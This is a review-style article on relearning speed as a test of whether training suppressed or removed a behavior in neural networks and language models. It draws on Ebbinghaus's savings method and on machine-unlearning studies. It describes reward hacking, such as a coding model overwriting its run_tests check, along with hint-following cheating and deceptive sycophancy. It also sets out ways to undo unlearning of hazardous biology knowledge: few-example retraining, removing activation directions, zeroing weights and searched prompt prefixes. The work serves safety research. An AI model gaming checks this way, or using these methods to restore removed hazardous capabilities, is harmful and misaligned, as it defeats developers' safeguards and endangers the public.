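# Relearning speed as a test of whether a learned behavior was suppressed or removed

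## What a relearning test measures

A relearning test measures how much of a behavior remains in a neural network after training has stopped the network from displaying it. The experimenter trains the network toward the old behavior again and records how fast it returns. The idea comes from nineteenth-century research on human memory, and researchers now apply it to language models that have learned behaviors their developers did not want.

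A relearning test measures how quickly a corrected behavior returns under new training, compared with how quickly a similar model learns it for the first time. For example, a coding model might be rewarded whenever its program passes a check by a function named run_tests. Through an oversight, the program can define its own run_tests, which replaces the real one. The model eventually writes a version that passes everything, is rewarded, and soon does the same on nearly every problem. The developers notice and train the model until it writes honest solutions again. Later, another team trains it on new problems with a grader that has the same flaw. If the overwriting returns within ten updates, while a similar model that never learned the trick needs a hundred, the correction seems to have left something behind. Whether that inference holds, and what that something might be, is disputed.

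### The kinds of training involved

Overwriting the tests is a case of reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward without doing the task the reward is meant to measure. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training strengthens whatever scored well, and here the score was only a proxy for a working program.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the main ways to correct such a model on a simple form of cheating. The researchers taught GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI language model, to follow planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. Some hints gave a professor's supposed opinion, for example, and others were scraps of fake grading code.

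Supervised fine-tuning gives the model finished examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar text more likely. The examples used to correct the cheating were 1,000 hinted questions, each with honest reasoning and the true answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. He et al. drew four answers per question and gave +1 for the true option and −1 for the planted one. Reinforcement learning can't reward a behavior that the model never produces on its own, which limits relearning as much as correction.

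Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or data. One common form, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make particular answers less likely. He and colleagues used it on the cheating answers, while training normally on questions without hints to preserve the model's other skills.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep the word for something stricter. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget set (the part whose influence should go) and *R* the retain set, which is everything else in *D*. Training involves chance, so each dataset yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning succeeds if the distribution of unlearned models lies within some tolerance τ of the distribution one would get by training from scratch on *R* alone:

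Dist(unlearned on *F*, trained on *R*) ≤ τ

On this definition a model that merely refuses to discuss the contents of *F* has unlearned nothing.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression means that a behavior no longer appears but what produced it is still in the model's weights, whereas removal means that what produced it is gone. The phrase "what produced it" is loose, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can make it precise.

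*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies suppression in a small network trained to stop reporting one attribute of its input. The network's output unit passes on any score above a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. After training, the score for the unwanted attribute can fall below the threshold but still carry useful information about the attribute. Restoring a single number, the unit's old bias, from a saved copy of the network partly brings the report back. This works less well when training was also free to change the network's internal representation, and the study does not establish that language models forget in the same way.

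Counting bad outputs cannot show whether a behavior was suppressed or removed, because many different settings of the weights give the same answers to any finite list of prompts. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by aim. Some change the weights to eliminate traces of the data. Others intervene on the prompt, the internal activations or the final output scores, and aim only to stop the model from producing the content. A successful method of either kind passes a test that checks whether the model produces the content. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) examined image classifiers treated with 12 unlearning methods and, for most of the methods, could restore much of the supposedly lost information from the intermediate layers.

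Output scores can make the wrong model look closer to removal. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the forget set may still give partly correct answers about that set's subject, while a model that refuses every question scores a perfect zero but resembles the retrained model much less.

### The protocol

A relearning test changes the weights and watches what happens, instead of only reading outputs. In full it has six steps.

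1. Train the behavior in, and record how much training that took.
2. Train it out. The result is the corrected model.
3. Confirm that the behavior is absent, and record the starting rate, which is how often the model still shows it just before relearning.
4. Train a copy of the corrected model toward the behavior again, either from examples or by reward.
5. Record the relearning time: the number of steps or examples before the behavior reaches a level fixed in advance.
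6. Give the same training to a never-trained baseline, a comparable model that skipped step 1, and compare the times.

The cheating experiment of He and colleagues follows most of this sequence. They took the questions the model answered correctly without a hint and measured how often a hint switched its answer to the planted one. Training on 2,000 questions, four fifths of them with hints, brought this rate to 70.3%. Supervised fine-tuning then cut it to 5.9%. Retraining on 500 cheating examples raised the rate only to 7.5%, but 2,000 examples raised it to 35.5%. The model corrected by reinforcement learning had a similar rate after correction, 6.6%, which rose to 36.3% after retraining. With a variant of reinforcement learning that makes the model recover from half-finished cheating answers, the rate was 2.0% after correction and 21.8% after retraining.

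These figures show the rate after a set number of examples, whereas the protocol measures how many examples it takes to reach an agreed rate. Both can be read from the same curve. If the agreed rate were 20%, the model corrected by fine-tuning would have a relearning time between 500 and 2,000 examples.

Step 3 is difficult for two reasons. First, a model can stop cheating because its general abilities are damaged. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, gradient ascent reduced cheating to 0.6%, the lowest rate of any method, but the model also gave the correct answer only 0.7% of the time when a hint was present. It had more or less stopped answering, so a later rise in cheating could simply mean that it had become coherent again. Second, a model may follow hints even before it is taught to cheat. GPT-OSS-20B followed hints on 26.1% of questions before it was trained to cheat, and the correction took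 it well below that level, so some of the rebound may be a return toward that original rate. Further training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints raised the fine-tuned model's rate from 5.9% to 11.1%.

Another experiment in the same paper shows what the baseline in step 6 adds. In it, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. The rate of such answers reached 29.5%, and fine-tuning on general safety examples reduced it to 3.83%. More insecure code then raised it to 7.21% after 2,000 examples and 14.82% after 18,000. On the same amounts of insecure code, the original model, with no earlier fine-tuning, went from 1.45% to 13.31% and then 26.52%. The corrected model therefore picked up the behavior more slowly than the original, although its rebound alone would look like a suppressed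 behavior resurfacing. The safety examples probably gave it some resistance, which would hide any head start left over from the first round. Without a comparison, a rebound shows little more than that the data can teach the behavior, and a fair comparison is itself hard to choose.

### Ebbinghaus's savings score

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus faced a similar problem with human memory. A person who can no longer recite a list may have lost it entirely or may be close to knowing it, and a recall test gives the same result in both cases. In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus proposed measuring what he called "hidden but yet existent dispositions" by comparing the work of relearning the list with the work needed when no such dispositions exist. In 163 double tests on himself, he memorized series of nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, waited between about twenty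 minutes and 31 days, and relearned them to the same standard.

His savings score is the fraction of the original effort that the second learning does not need:

savings = (*L* − *L*ₜ) / *L*

Here *L* is the time for first learning and *L*ₜ the time for relearning after a delay *t*. A score of 0 means that relearning took as long as first learning, 0.5 that it took half as long, and 1 that nothing needed relearning (Murre and Chessa, 2022, *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*). Ebbinghaus saved 58% of the original learning time after 19 minutes, 33.7% after a day, and about a fifth after a month.

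Suppose the coding model first needed 80 updates before it overwrote its tests on half of all problems, and that after correction it needs 20. The savings are (80 − 20) / 80 = 0.75. If it needed 80 again, the savings would be 0. If it needed 100, they would be −0.25, meaning that the corrected model learns the behavior more slowly than the original did. Ebbinghaus had to use himself as the comparison because nobody can restore a person to the state before learning. With a network, the experimenter can keep a copy from before step 1 and measure *L* on that copy, under the same conditions as the relearning run.

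The score has an attractive property under one assumption. Suppose that memory strength grows in proportion to learning time, at a rate ν, so that reaching the required standard takes a strength of ν*L*. After the delay a fraction *f*(*t*) of that strength survives, and relearning has to supply the rest:

ν*L* = ν*L* · *f*(*t*) + ν*L*ₜ

Dividing by ν*L* and rearranging gives (*L* − *L*ₜ) / *L* = *f*(*t*). The savings score therefore equals the surviving fraction, regardless of how strong the original learning was or what standard the experimenter set. Murre and Chessa call the measure pure in this sense. They also show that proportional growth fits Ebbinghaus's data closely. If growth is not proportional, a higher score does not show how much more memory survived.

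We have little reason to expect a behavior in a language model to grow in proportion to the number of training examples. In the cheating experiment, the first 500 examples added 1.6 percentage points and the next 1,500 added 28. So a score of 0.75 for the coding model would mean that relearning was four times as fast, not that three quarters of the behavior had survived.

French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, credit the first use of savings in neural networks to Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*. Catastrophic interference is a network's tendency to lose old material abruptly when it learns something new. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained a small network on 16 addition problems involving the number 1, and then on problems involving 2. After five passes through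 the new set, the network got an average of only 2.8 of the 16 old problems right.

To test whether the old answers were gone, Hetherington and Seidenberg trained the network on the 1s together with problems involving 3, which it had never seen. If the network had lost the 1s completely, both sets should have taken equally long to learn. Accuracy on the 1s rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes, but over the first five passes the network did about equally well on the 3s. The savings became clear only over 25 passes, in which the network made significantly fewer errors on the 1s. A control network trained on both sets from scratch learned them equally easily, which rules out the possibility that the 1s were easier problems. They concluded that error scores may not capture everything a model has learned.

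French and Chater later used savings to compare training methods, taking faster relearning to mean less forgetting. They tested items one at a time and restored the network's saved weights before each test, so that relearning one item could not help with the next.

### Four views of a fast return

In the addition network, the old and new problems were equally hard, and the network had no other training to draw on. A language model relearns any behavior with a vast amount of earlier training behind it, and researchers disagree about what fast relearning then shows. Some hold that it shows the behavior was only suppressed, an argument developed furthest in work on machine unlearning. Others reply that it proves little about what the model kept, because a model can learn something quickly for reasons unrelated to having learned it before. A more practical position is that relearning speed matters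 regardless of what the model kept, because a model that reverts after a little further training is a risk to whoever trains it next. Some also doubt that removal has a clear meaning for a pretrained model, which may have had the ingredients of the behavior before anyone trained it to show that behavior.

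## The case that fast relearning shows a behavior was only suppressed

In the coding example, the corrected model relearns the behavior in ten updates, while the never-trained model needs a hundred. Both models get the same problems, grader and optimizer (the procedure that turns scores into weight changes). They differ only in their weights, so the corrected model's weights must account for the ninety updates saved. The obvious candidate is whatever the first round of training built. On this view, the correction changed what the model writes but left most of what that training built in place, since otherwise the second round would have had to rebuild it.

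Another version of the argument is based on the content of the relearning data. Sometimes the data are too few, or too unrelated to the subject, to have taught the model what it produces after relearning, so the model must have learned it earlier.

Both forms come from research on unlearning, where the target is usually knowledge rather than a habit such as cheating. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) states that unlearning is not reliable if the model rapidly recovers the knowledge that someone tried to erase.

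### Relearn time in image classifiers

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) used relearning speed to test unlearning methods that looked successful. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories, and on Lacuna-10, which contains faces of ten celebrities. They then tried to make each network forget either a whole class or 100 images from one class.

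Two of the methods they tried were simple. "Negative gradient" performs gradient ascent on the images to forget. "Random labels" gives those images random labels and continues training. When the task was to forget one celebrity entirely, both methods looked good. A network retrained without that person's photographs got all of them wrong and had an 18.4% error rate on the general test set. The negative-gradient network matched both figures. The random-label network came close, with error rates of 90.2% on the photographs and 18.8% on the test set.

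Golatkar and colleagues then trained each scrubbed network on the full dataset again and counted the epochs, or passes through the data, until its loss fell below a fixed threshold. The negative-gradient and random-label networks relearned the forgotten images very quickly, which the researchers took to mean that these methods had removed very little information. They also tested two methods of their own, which add noise to the weights to destroy information specific to the forgotten images. Those networks took longer to relearn, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the images. The noise also raised errors on the remaining faces in the training set from zero to about 3%.

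The standard throughout was a network retrained without the forgotten data, because such a network can still classify some of that data correctly. When the task was to forget only 100 images of one person, the retrained network had other photographs of the same person to learn from, and it misclassified only 15.3% of the 100. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 19.3%. If a scrubbed network misclassifies all the forgotten images, its odd errors may draw attention to them.

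More generally, anyone can guess some facts about data they have never seen, for example that a photograph of a face probably shows two eyes. What matters is how much more the weights reveal about the forgotten data than the remaining data would. Let *w* be the trained weights and S(*w*) the weights after scrubbing. Let S₀ be some procedure that makes no use of the forgotten data, and *f* any test that someone might run on the weights. With *D* and *R* as in the definition of Yoon and colleagues, scrubbing succeeds against the test *f* if

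KL( P(*f*(S(*w*)) | *D*) ‖ P(*f*(S₀(*w*)) | *R*) ) = 0

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. If it is zero between the scrubbed and retrained networks' results on a test, such as relearn time, the result doesn't reveal whether a network ever saw the forgotten data. A scrubbed network fails by this definition if it reliably relearns faster or, strictly, more slowly than the retrained one, however good its error rates look.

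The argument is strongest here because Golatkar and colleagues could compare against a small classifier retrained without the forget set. Retraining a large language model without each forget set takes far more compute, and the best-known relearning experiments on language models had no such comparison.

### Jogging a language model's memory

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, worked around the missing baseline by keeping the answers out of the relearning data and then checking whether the model's output contained them. Earlier tests had generally retrained models on the forgotten material itself, so a model might have learned the answers from the retraining. One such test used the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the questions the model was then asked.

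Their cleanest test used TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors who could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten of these authors. For each author they then chose one book, removed every item that mentioned it, and retrained the model on some of the remaining items. In one example, the retraining data mentioned only the author's "Promise by the Seine", and the model again produced the missing title, "Le Petit Sultan". After light unlearning, the model recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder, and the success rate fell when retraining continued beyond 40 steps.

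Hu and colleagues also tried WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. They used gradient ascent to unlearn this material from Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. For relearning, they picked 15 of the questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They checked that no paragraph directly answered a test question. Another language model graded Zephyr's answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after relearning, which was close to the original model's score.

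Some of that rise may reflect recovered fluency rather than hazardous knowledge. The grade measures how relevant an answer is to the question, and a sample answer from the unlearned model is close to gibberish, so training on any well-formed text might have restored part of the score. The TOFU result is harder to explain by fluency, because a fluent model still could not guess an invented title.

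To find out why relearning works even with loosely related text, Hu and colleagues built an artificial case. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on strings of common English names until it could recite them, varying how many times the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the same strings cut off just after "Anthony", so the retraining text never included "Mark" after it. After 17 steps, they tested the model on 100 new prompts ending in "Anthony". It completed the pair on all 100 prompts if the pair had appeared seven times in the original strings, on 97 if it had appeared five times, on 23 if three times, and on none if once.

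Their explanation is that common unlearning methods lower the probability of each word in the forgotten text but leave the associations between words intact. Once "Anthony" becomes likely again, so does "Mark". The result for a single occurrence is a rough control, since it shows that training on strings ending in "Anthony" does not itself teach a model to write "Mark". How strongly the pair returned depended on how well the model had originally learned it, as one would expect if the association had survived.

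The results also depended on the relearning text. A list of women's names brought the pair back on 20% of prompts, and gibberish did so on 9%. Gibberish cannot teach anything about Anthony or Mark, so the training there probably just disturbed whatever was suppressing the pair. Hu and colleagues attributed the difference to how closely the text is related to the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) later found that, on TOFU, similar sentence structure does more to bring back forgotten answers than a shared topic does.

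### Five examples and the WMDP-Bio result

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) report another experiment on Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on five examples raised it to 62.4%.

Łucki and colleagues used a publicly released copy of Zephyr-7B that had already been trained with an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU trains some of the model's early layers to produce a fixed noise vector when the text concerns a hazardous subject, and to leave their output unchanged for other text. The unlearned model scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. This is little better than guessing, which would score about 25% because each question has four options.

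The best result with five examples was 62.4%. The examples came from the forget set, which for this model consisted of abstracts of scientific papers. The researchers trained on the five abstracts one at a time and went through them three times, for 15 updates in all. The model regained about 94% of the accuracy it had lost, even though five abstracts can't contain the answers to several hundred questions.

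They reached almost the same accuracy without any hazardous material. Training on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology and shares nothing with the forget set, brought accuracy to 61.6%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points.

Łucki and colleagues had no model that lacked the knowledge, but they had one that had almost certainly kept it. They trained another copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on these subjects, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard safety method. Researchers generally accept that such training teaches a model to withhold what it knows. The team also tried negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable method related to gradient ascent.

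| Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning or refusal training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 5 forget-set examples (best result) | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The model treated with RMU recovered more than the one trained to refuse. If quick recovery indicates suppression, RMU looks at least as much like suppression as refusal training does. NPO resisted recovery better, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in it, although it also damaged the model's general knowledge more. After 1,000 retain-set examples, the models from all three methods had recovered fully.

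Other experiments from the same year mostly support the RMU result. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained the same public model and also recovered most of the lost accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that a model treated with RMU relearned easily when tested with multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences properly again. Picking the right letter is easier than explaining the answer, so 62.4% may overstate how much usable knowledge had returned.

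### Why so little training could be enough

People who hold this view argue that relearning is fast because most of the computation behind the old answer still works. A model's answer comes at the end of a long computation. Training can stop an unwanted answer by blocking or diverting the result somewhere along the way, without dismantling the rest of the computation, and it tends to stop changing the weights once the output is acceptable. When someone later trains the model toward the old answer, the optimizer only has to reconnect the intact computation to the output, which a small change to the weights can do. A model that never had this computation has to learn it first, which takes more training.

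One of the cruder methods that Golatkar and colleagues tested is an almost literal example of suppression. They replaced the row of final-layer weights that produced the forgotten class's score with random numbers. The network then got every image of that class wrong, although its earlier layers were unchanged. It relearned the class quickly because it had to rebuild only that row.

In language models nobody knows in advance where the block is, but Łucki and colleagues found ways to remove it without teaching the model anything. They compared the internal activations of the original and unlearned models to find the direction in which unlearning had shifted them at each layer. They then removed the activations' component along that direction while the RMU model was answering. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, without any change to the weights. This is stronger evidence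 of suppression than any relearning test, because the model had no training from which to learn the answers. The directions came partly from the original model, but accuracy still reached between 52.5% and 54.6% when the researchers estimated them from the unlearned model alone.

They also looked for the weights responsible for the lost accuracy. These made up 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, and setting them to zero raised accuracy to 54.0%. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a similar mechanism, in which unlearning leaves the target knowledge in place and trains other neurons to suppress it.

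The explanation fits some methods better than others. With NPO, deleting the directions brought accuracy only to 45.1%, and removing the responsible weights only to 40.4%. Either NPO had damaged more of the underlying mechanism, or its block was spread too widely for these tools to find. If the explanation is right, a possible remedy is to train a fresh network on the corrected model's outputs, so that none of the old weights carry over.

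### The premise about a model without the behavior

Łucki and colleagues wrote that some relearning is unavoidable, but that in their experiments it happened at a "disproportionately fast rate". That raises the question of what rate would have been proportionate. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The corrected model regains the behavior after a small amount of training.
2. A comparable model that never had the behavior would need much more of the same training.
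3. The difference is due to what the first training left in the weights.
4. So the correction suppressed the behavior and did not remove it.

Researchers who run relearning experiments on language models often establish the first step but assume the second, which is not obviously true. A large pretrained model can learn many things from a few examples, and critics argue that it would often learn the behavior just as fast if it had never learned it before. Keeping the answers out of the relearning data, as Hu and colleagues did, avoids this problem for facts that a model could not guess. It helps less with a habit such as overwriting tests, which a capable model could work out for itself.

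In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) tested the premise directly by training small language models to predict each move in records of chess games. Some models saw replies to check in the games but were never trained to predict them. Others learned to answer check and then lost the skill, for example through gradient ascent or a method like RMU. Before restoring the training signal, Marosi and Antal matched the models on how well they predicted the rest of the game and how much probability they gave to legal replies to check. The models that had never been trained on those replies needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn the skill as the models that had once had it.

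The models that had gone through gradient ascent recovered even when Marosi and Antal resumed ordinary training with the replies to check still left out. Within 12 steps, these models gave legal replies 81% to 91% of the combined probability they assigned to legal moves and moves that left the king in danger. The never-trained models barely changed. For chess, then, the premise holds, and the skill had plainly survived the unlearning.

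The advantage from earlier training varies. Marosi and Antal removed the signal for subject-verb agreement in models trained on web text. The never-trained models needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as much data as the previously trained models, so in some comparisons the never-trained models learned slightly faster. A model can largely learn agreement from the rest of the language, so earlier training saves little.

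The chess experiments also show how a poor comparison can make the premise look true when it isn't. Starting from their most advanced checkpoints, the models never trained to answer check learned to do so with less than 1% of the data that a network with random weights needed, not counting a short warm-up. Compared with the random network, they would have seemed to be remembering a skill they had never been taught.

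Even a real head start may be small. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language, switched them to another until they could no longer recognize the first, and then retrained them on the first. These models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models never trained on that language. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with a third language, so the advantage did not come merely from early training on some other language. Much of the advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the models' earliest layers with those of a model never trained on the language.

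On Ebbinghaus's scale that is a savings score of about 0.14. Some of the first language had survived in the lower layers, but relearning it still took most of the training needed to learn it the first time. The strong form of the view, that most of the behavior was still there, requires much larger savings. A suppressed behavior can even take longer to relearn than a new one takes to learn. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that networks trained on an artificial grammar took longer to relearn the lowest-level rules than a random network took to learn them, because training first had to undo the suppression.

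## The case that fast relearning proves little about what was kept

Skeptics argue that quick relearning does not show that a model kept a behavior, although they accept that a model that kept it will usually relearn it quickly. Relearning time measures how much training a model needs to produce a behavior, and a model can need little training even for a behavior it has never learned. It may be capable enough to pick the behavior up at once, or the relearning data may teach it efficiently.

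Models with the same knowledge can recover different amounts depending on the training settings. In relearning runs on WMDP-Bio, *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) found almost no recovery after cutting the learning rate, which scales each weight change, to a tenth of its usual value.

### Teaching during the test

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the skeptical case in most detail in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They argue that the usual tests can't show whether unlearning works, because a test may put new information into the model and because its result depends on the task.

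To check for new information, they turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of its 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others. Facts about one invented author should not help with questions about another, yet accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. The model had no earlier knowledge of the authors to recover, so it must have picked up regularities in the benchmark. For instance, correct options might be more specific than wrong ones, and some of the gain could come from learning to answer with a letter. An unlearned model would improve for the same reasons, and a relearning test would count the improvement as recovered knowledge.

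Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about prompts. Łucki and colleagues had restored a model's biology score with five training examples. They also raised it to nearly 55% without training, by searching for a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to put before each question. Naming one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 55% of about 1,300 answers come to 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits, which is enough for those answers. But the search used fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how the string could have come to contain the answers to the others.

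A second prompt experiment provides stronger evidence. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test questions until it overfitted them, then used that copy and seven of the questions to search for a string. When they put the string before questions to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the string may instead have helped a small model use knowledge it already had. Under either explanation, the gain did not come from reversing unlearning, because the original model had never undergone any.

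### The same model under different tests

Relearning time also depends on the format of the retraining data. Feng and colleagues used NPO to make one model unlearn multiple-choice questions and RMU to make another unlearn running text. They then retrained separate copies of each model on each format. Relearning tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. The copies of each model started with identical weights, so the difference in speed cannot come from a difference in what they had kept.

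The scoring method matters as well. For a question *q* with options *a*₁ to *a*₄, one method takes the letter that the model finds most likely after reading the question and the options. The other ignores the letters and takes the option whose words have the highest average log-probability:

answer = the *a* that maximizes (1/|*a*|) · log Pr(*a* | *q*)

Here |*a*| is the number of tokens in the option. Retrained models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored by letter, but not when scored by text. The shortfall was clearest for NPO. The prompt attack showed a similar gap, with accuracy of 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out.

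Feng and colleagues also searched for the shortest added text that would make a model give the right answer, and compared the original Zephyr-7B with versions treated by RMU and NPO. Both treated versions did slightly worse than the original when the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, and much worse when that letter had to be the most likely next token. When the models had to write the answer, the RMU version generally did worse than the original and the NPO version tended to do better. By that last measure, RMU hid the knowledge more effectively than NPO, but in Łucki and colleagues' retraining experiments, RMU was easier to undo. A ranking of methods by relearning speed may therefore not hold for other tasks.

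Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible and reflect the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing. They recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add, and report leakage across several formats. They also recommend memorization tests as a strict standard. If a very short prompt makes a model recite a forgotten passage, the passage is almost certainly still there, but failing to find such a prompt doesn't show whether it is gone. Their experiments cover only a few unlearning methods and academic benchmarks, which is enough to show that the flaws exist but not how much of any published recovery they explain.

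### Sentence structure and shared topic

When training on harmless text brought back forgotten material, Hu and colleagues attributed this to the two being close in subject. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, supports this explanation. Training on text with little relevance to the forgotten subject brought back some of the old answers, and training on closely related text brought back more.

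*Rethinking Benign Relearning* traces much of that pattern to the amount of training. The sets of text in BLUR differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more updates. When every set got the same number of updates and each run was scored at its best point, related text lost most of its advantage. On questions about Harry Potter, training on *Lorem ipsum* filler worked about as well as training on passages about Harry.

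The main experiment separates topic from sentence structure. The researchers started with a Llama-2-7b model that knew all 200 TOFU authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then tested whether it could again give an author's full name when told the place and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, so the forgotten names appeared in it. The other set asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same wording as the test. The researchers measured the similarity of two sentences by

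Sim(*s*₁, *s*₂) = 1 − *d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) / max(|*s*₁|, |*s*₂|)

where *d* is the number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other and |*s*| is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the same-author set and 0.45 for the same-wording set.

| Relearning steps | Names recovered: same authors, other questions | Names recovered: other authors, same wording |
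|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

These percentages rest on ten names at most, but the pattern also held for other unlearning methods and for Phi-1.5.

The proposed explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers. Nearly every answer began with words like "The full name of the author is", so training could make the whole answer unlikely by making that opening unlikely, with much less change to the name itself. Retraining on questions with the same wording would then restore the opening, and the model would complete it with the name. When the researchers tested this by supplying the opening, the unlearned model gave the right name about 90% of the time without any retraining.

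A model trained without the ten authors produced none of their names after the same retraining on either set, so the unlearned model did recover the names from memory. But the speed of recovery depended on how well the retraining data repaired a sentence pattern. The unlearned model held the same names before both runs, yet a tester who used only the first set would have concluded that they were gone. A failure to relearn is therefore weak evidence of removal, and the speed of successful relearning doesn't show how much the model had kept.

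Training on nonsense also had this effect. In another experiment, the researchers took sentences from a biochemistry article that a model had unlearned and replaced the key terms with unrelated words, so that "caravans" contained a "basilican" motif. After about 24 steps of training on these sentences, the model answered questions about the article almost as well as it had before unlearning. It may have improved partly because it regained its fluency.

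As a remedy, they propose varying the wording of the questions before unlearning. GPT-4o paraphrased the questions in the forget set, which cut their average similarity to the same-wording relearning set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 unlearning steps on the varied questions, no names returned during relearning, and supplying the opening of the answer no longer produced them. Unlearning also took fewer steps and did less damage. The model scored an average of 0.31 on the authors it was supposed to remember, against 0.16 with the original questions.

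### The argument from general ability

Skeptics also argue that, even if the relearning data and scoring are sound, a capable model can learn a simple behavior from a few examples whether or not it ever had it. For example, a coding model that has never overwritten a test can already define a function and replace an earlier definition with a later one. It only needs to learn that it should do this to run_tests. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) makes the general point that a pretrained model is unlikely to lack any ability relevant to a fine-tuning task.

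Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, show how one example can be enough for a learner to identify which rule to follow. Suppose the learner can already follow any of *m* rules and considers them equally likely. An example that fits only one of them removes all log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty. With 1,024 rules, that is 10 bits, even if the example's answer is just yes or no.

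They also define a quantity that could serve as a unit for an injection budget. Before each update, the model's loss on the next training answer, in bits, is the information that the answer still has to supply. Their measure adds up these losses over *n* examples and subtracts what the fully trained model would need for *n* new ones:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *n* · *L*_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on question *x*ᵢ with answer *y*ᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ are the weights before that example, θ* are the final weights, and *L*_test is the average loss on new data. The excess description length estimates how much generally useful information passed from the data into the weights. A large improvement from few bits suggests that training drew out an ability the model already had, while learning a new ability should take many more bits. The framework so far covers only supervised fine-tuning.

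A low bit count would show that the model was close to the behavior when relearning began. That could be true of both a corrected model and a capable model that had never overwritten a test, so a low count would not identify a suppressed behavior. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction between making accessible behaviors more likely and extending what a model can reach. Knowing that a model was corrected is not enough to determine which of these happened when it relearned.

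Tang and Khanna's results in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) suggest how much ten examples can teach a model. They studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that endorsed a user's false belief when instructed to please the user. Training the models to answer as they would without that instruction cut the rate of such answers to 1.1% in one and 4.9% in the other. Ten steps on deceptive examples then raised it to 65.2% and 82.5%. The same ten examples also changed the original models, which then endorsed the false belief on 44% and 31% of the questions where they had not done so before.

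Some of the rebound could therefore be new learning, although Tang and Khanna stress that the old behavior came back far more readily than the examples could teach it. Their comparison could mislead in either direction, because the original models already had the habit of giving in on most questions, but the remaining questions were the ones on which they had not given in. In the insecure-code experiment of He and colleagues, the original model had no such habit and learned the harmful behavior faster than the corrected model did.

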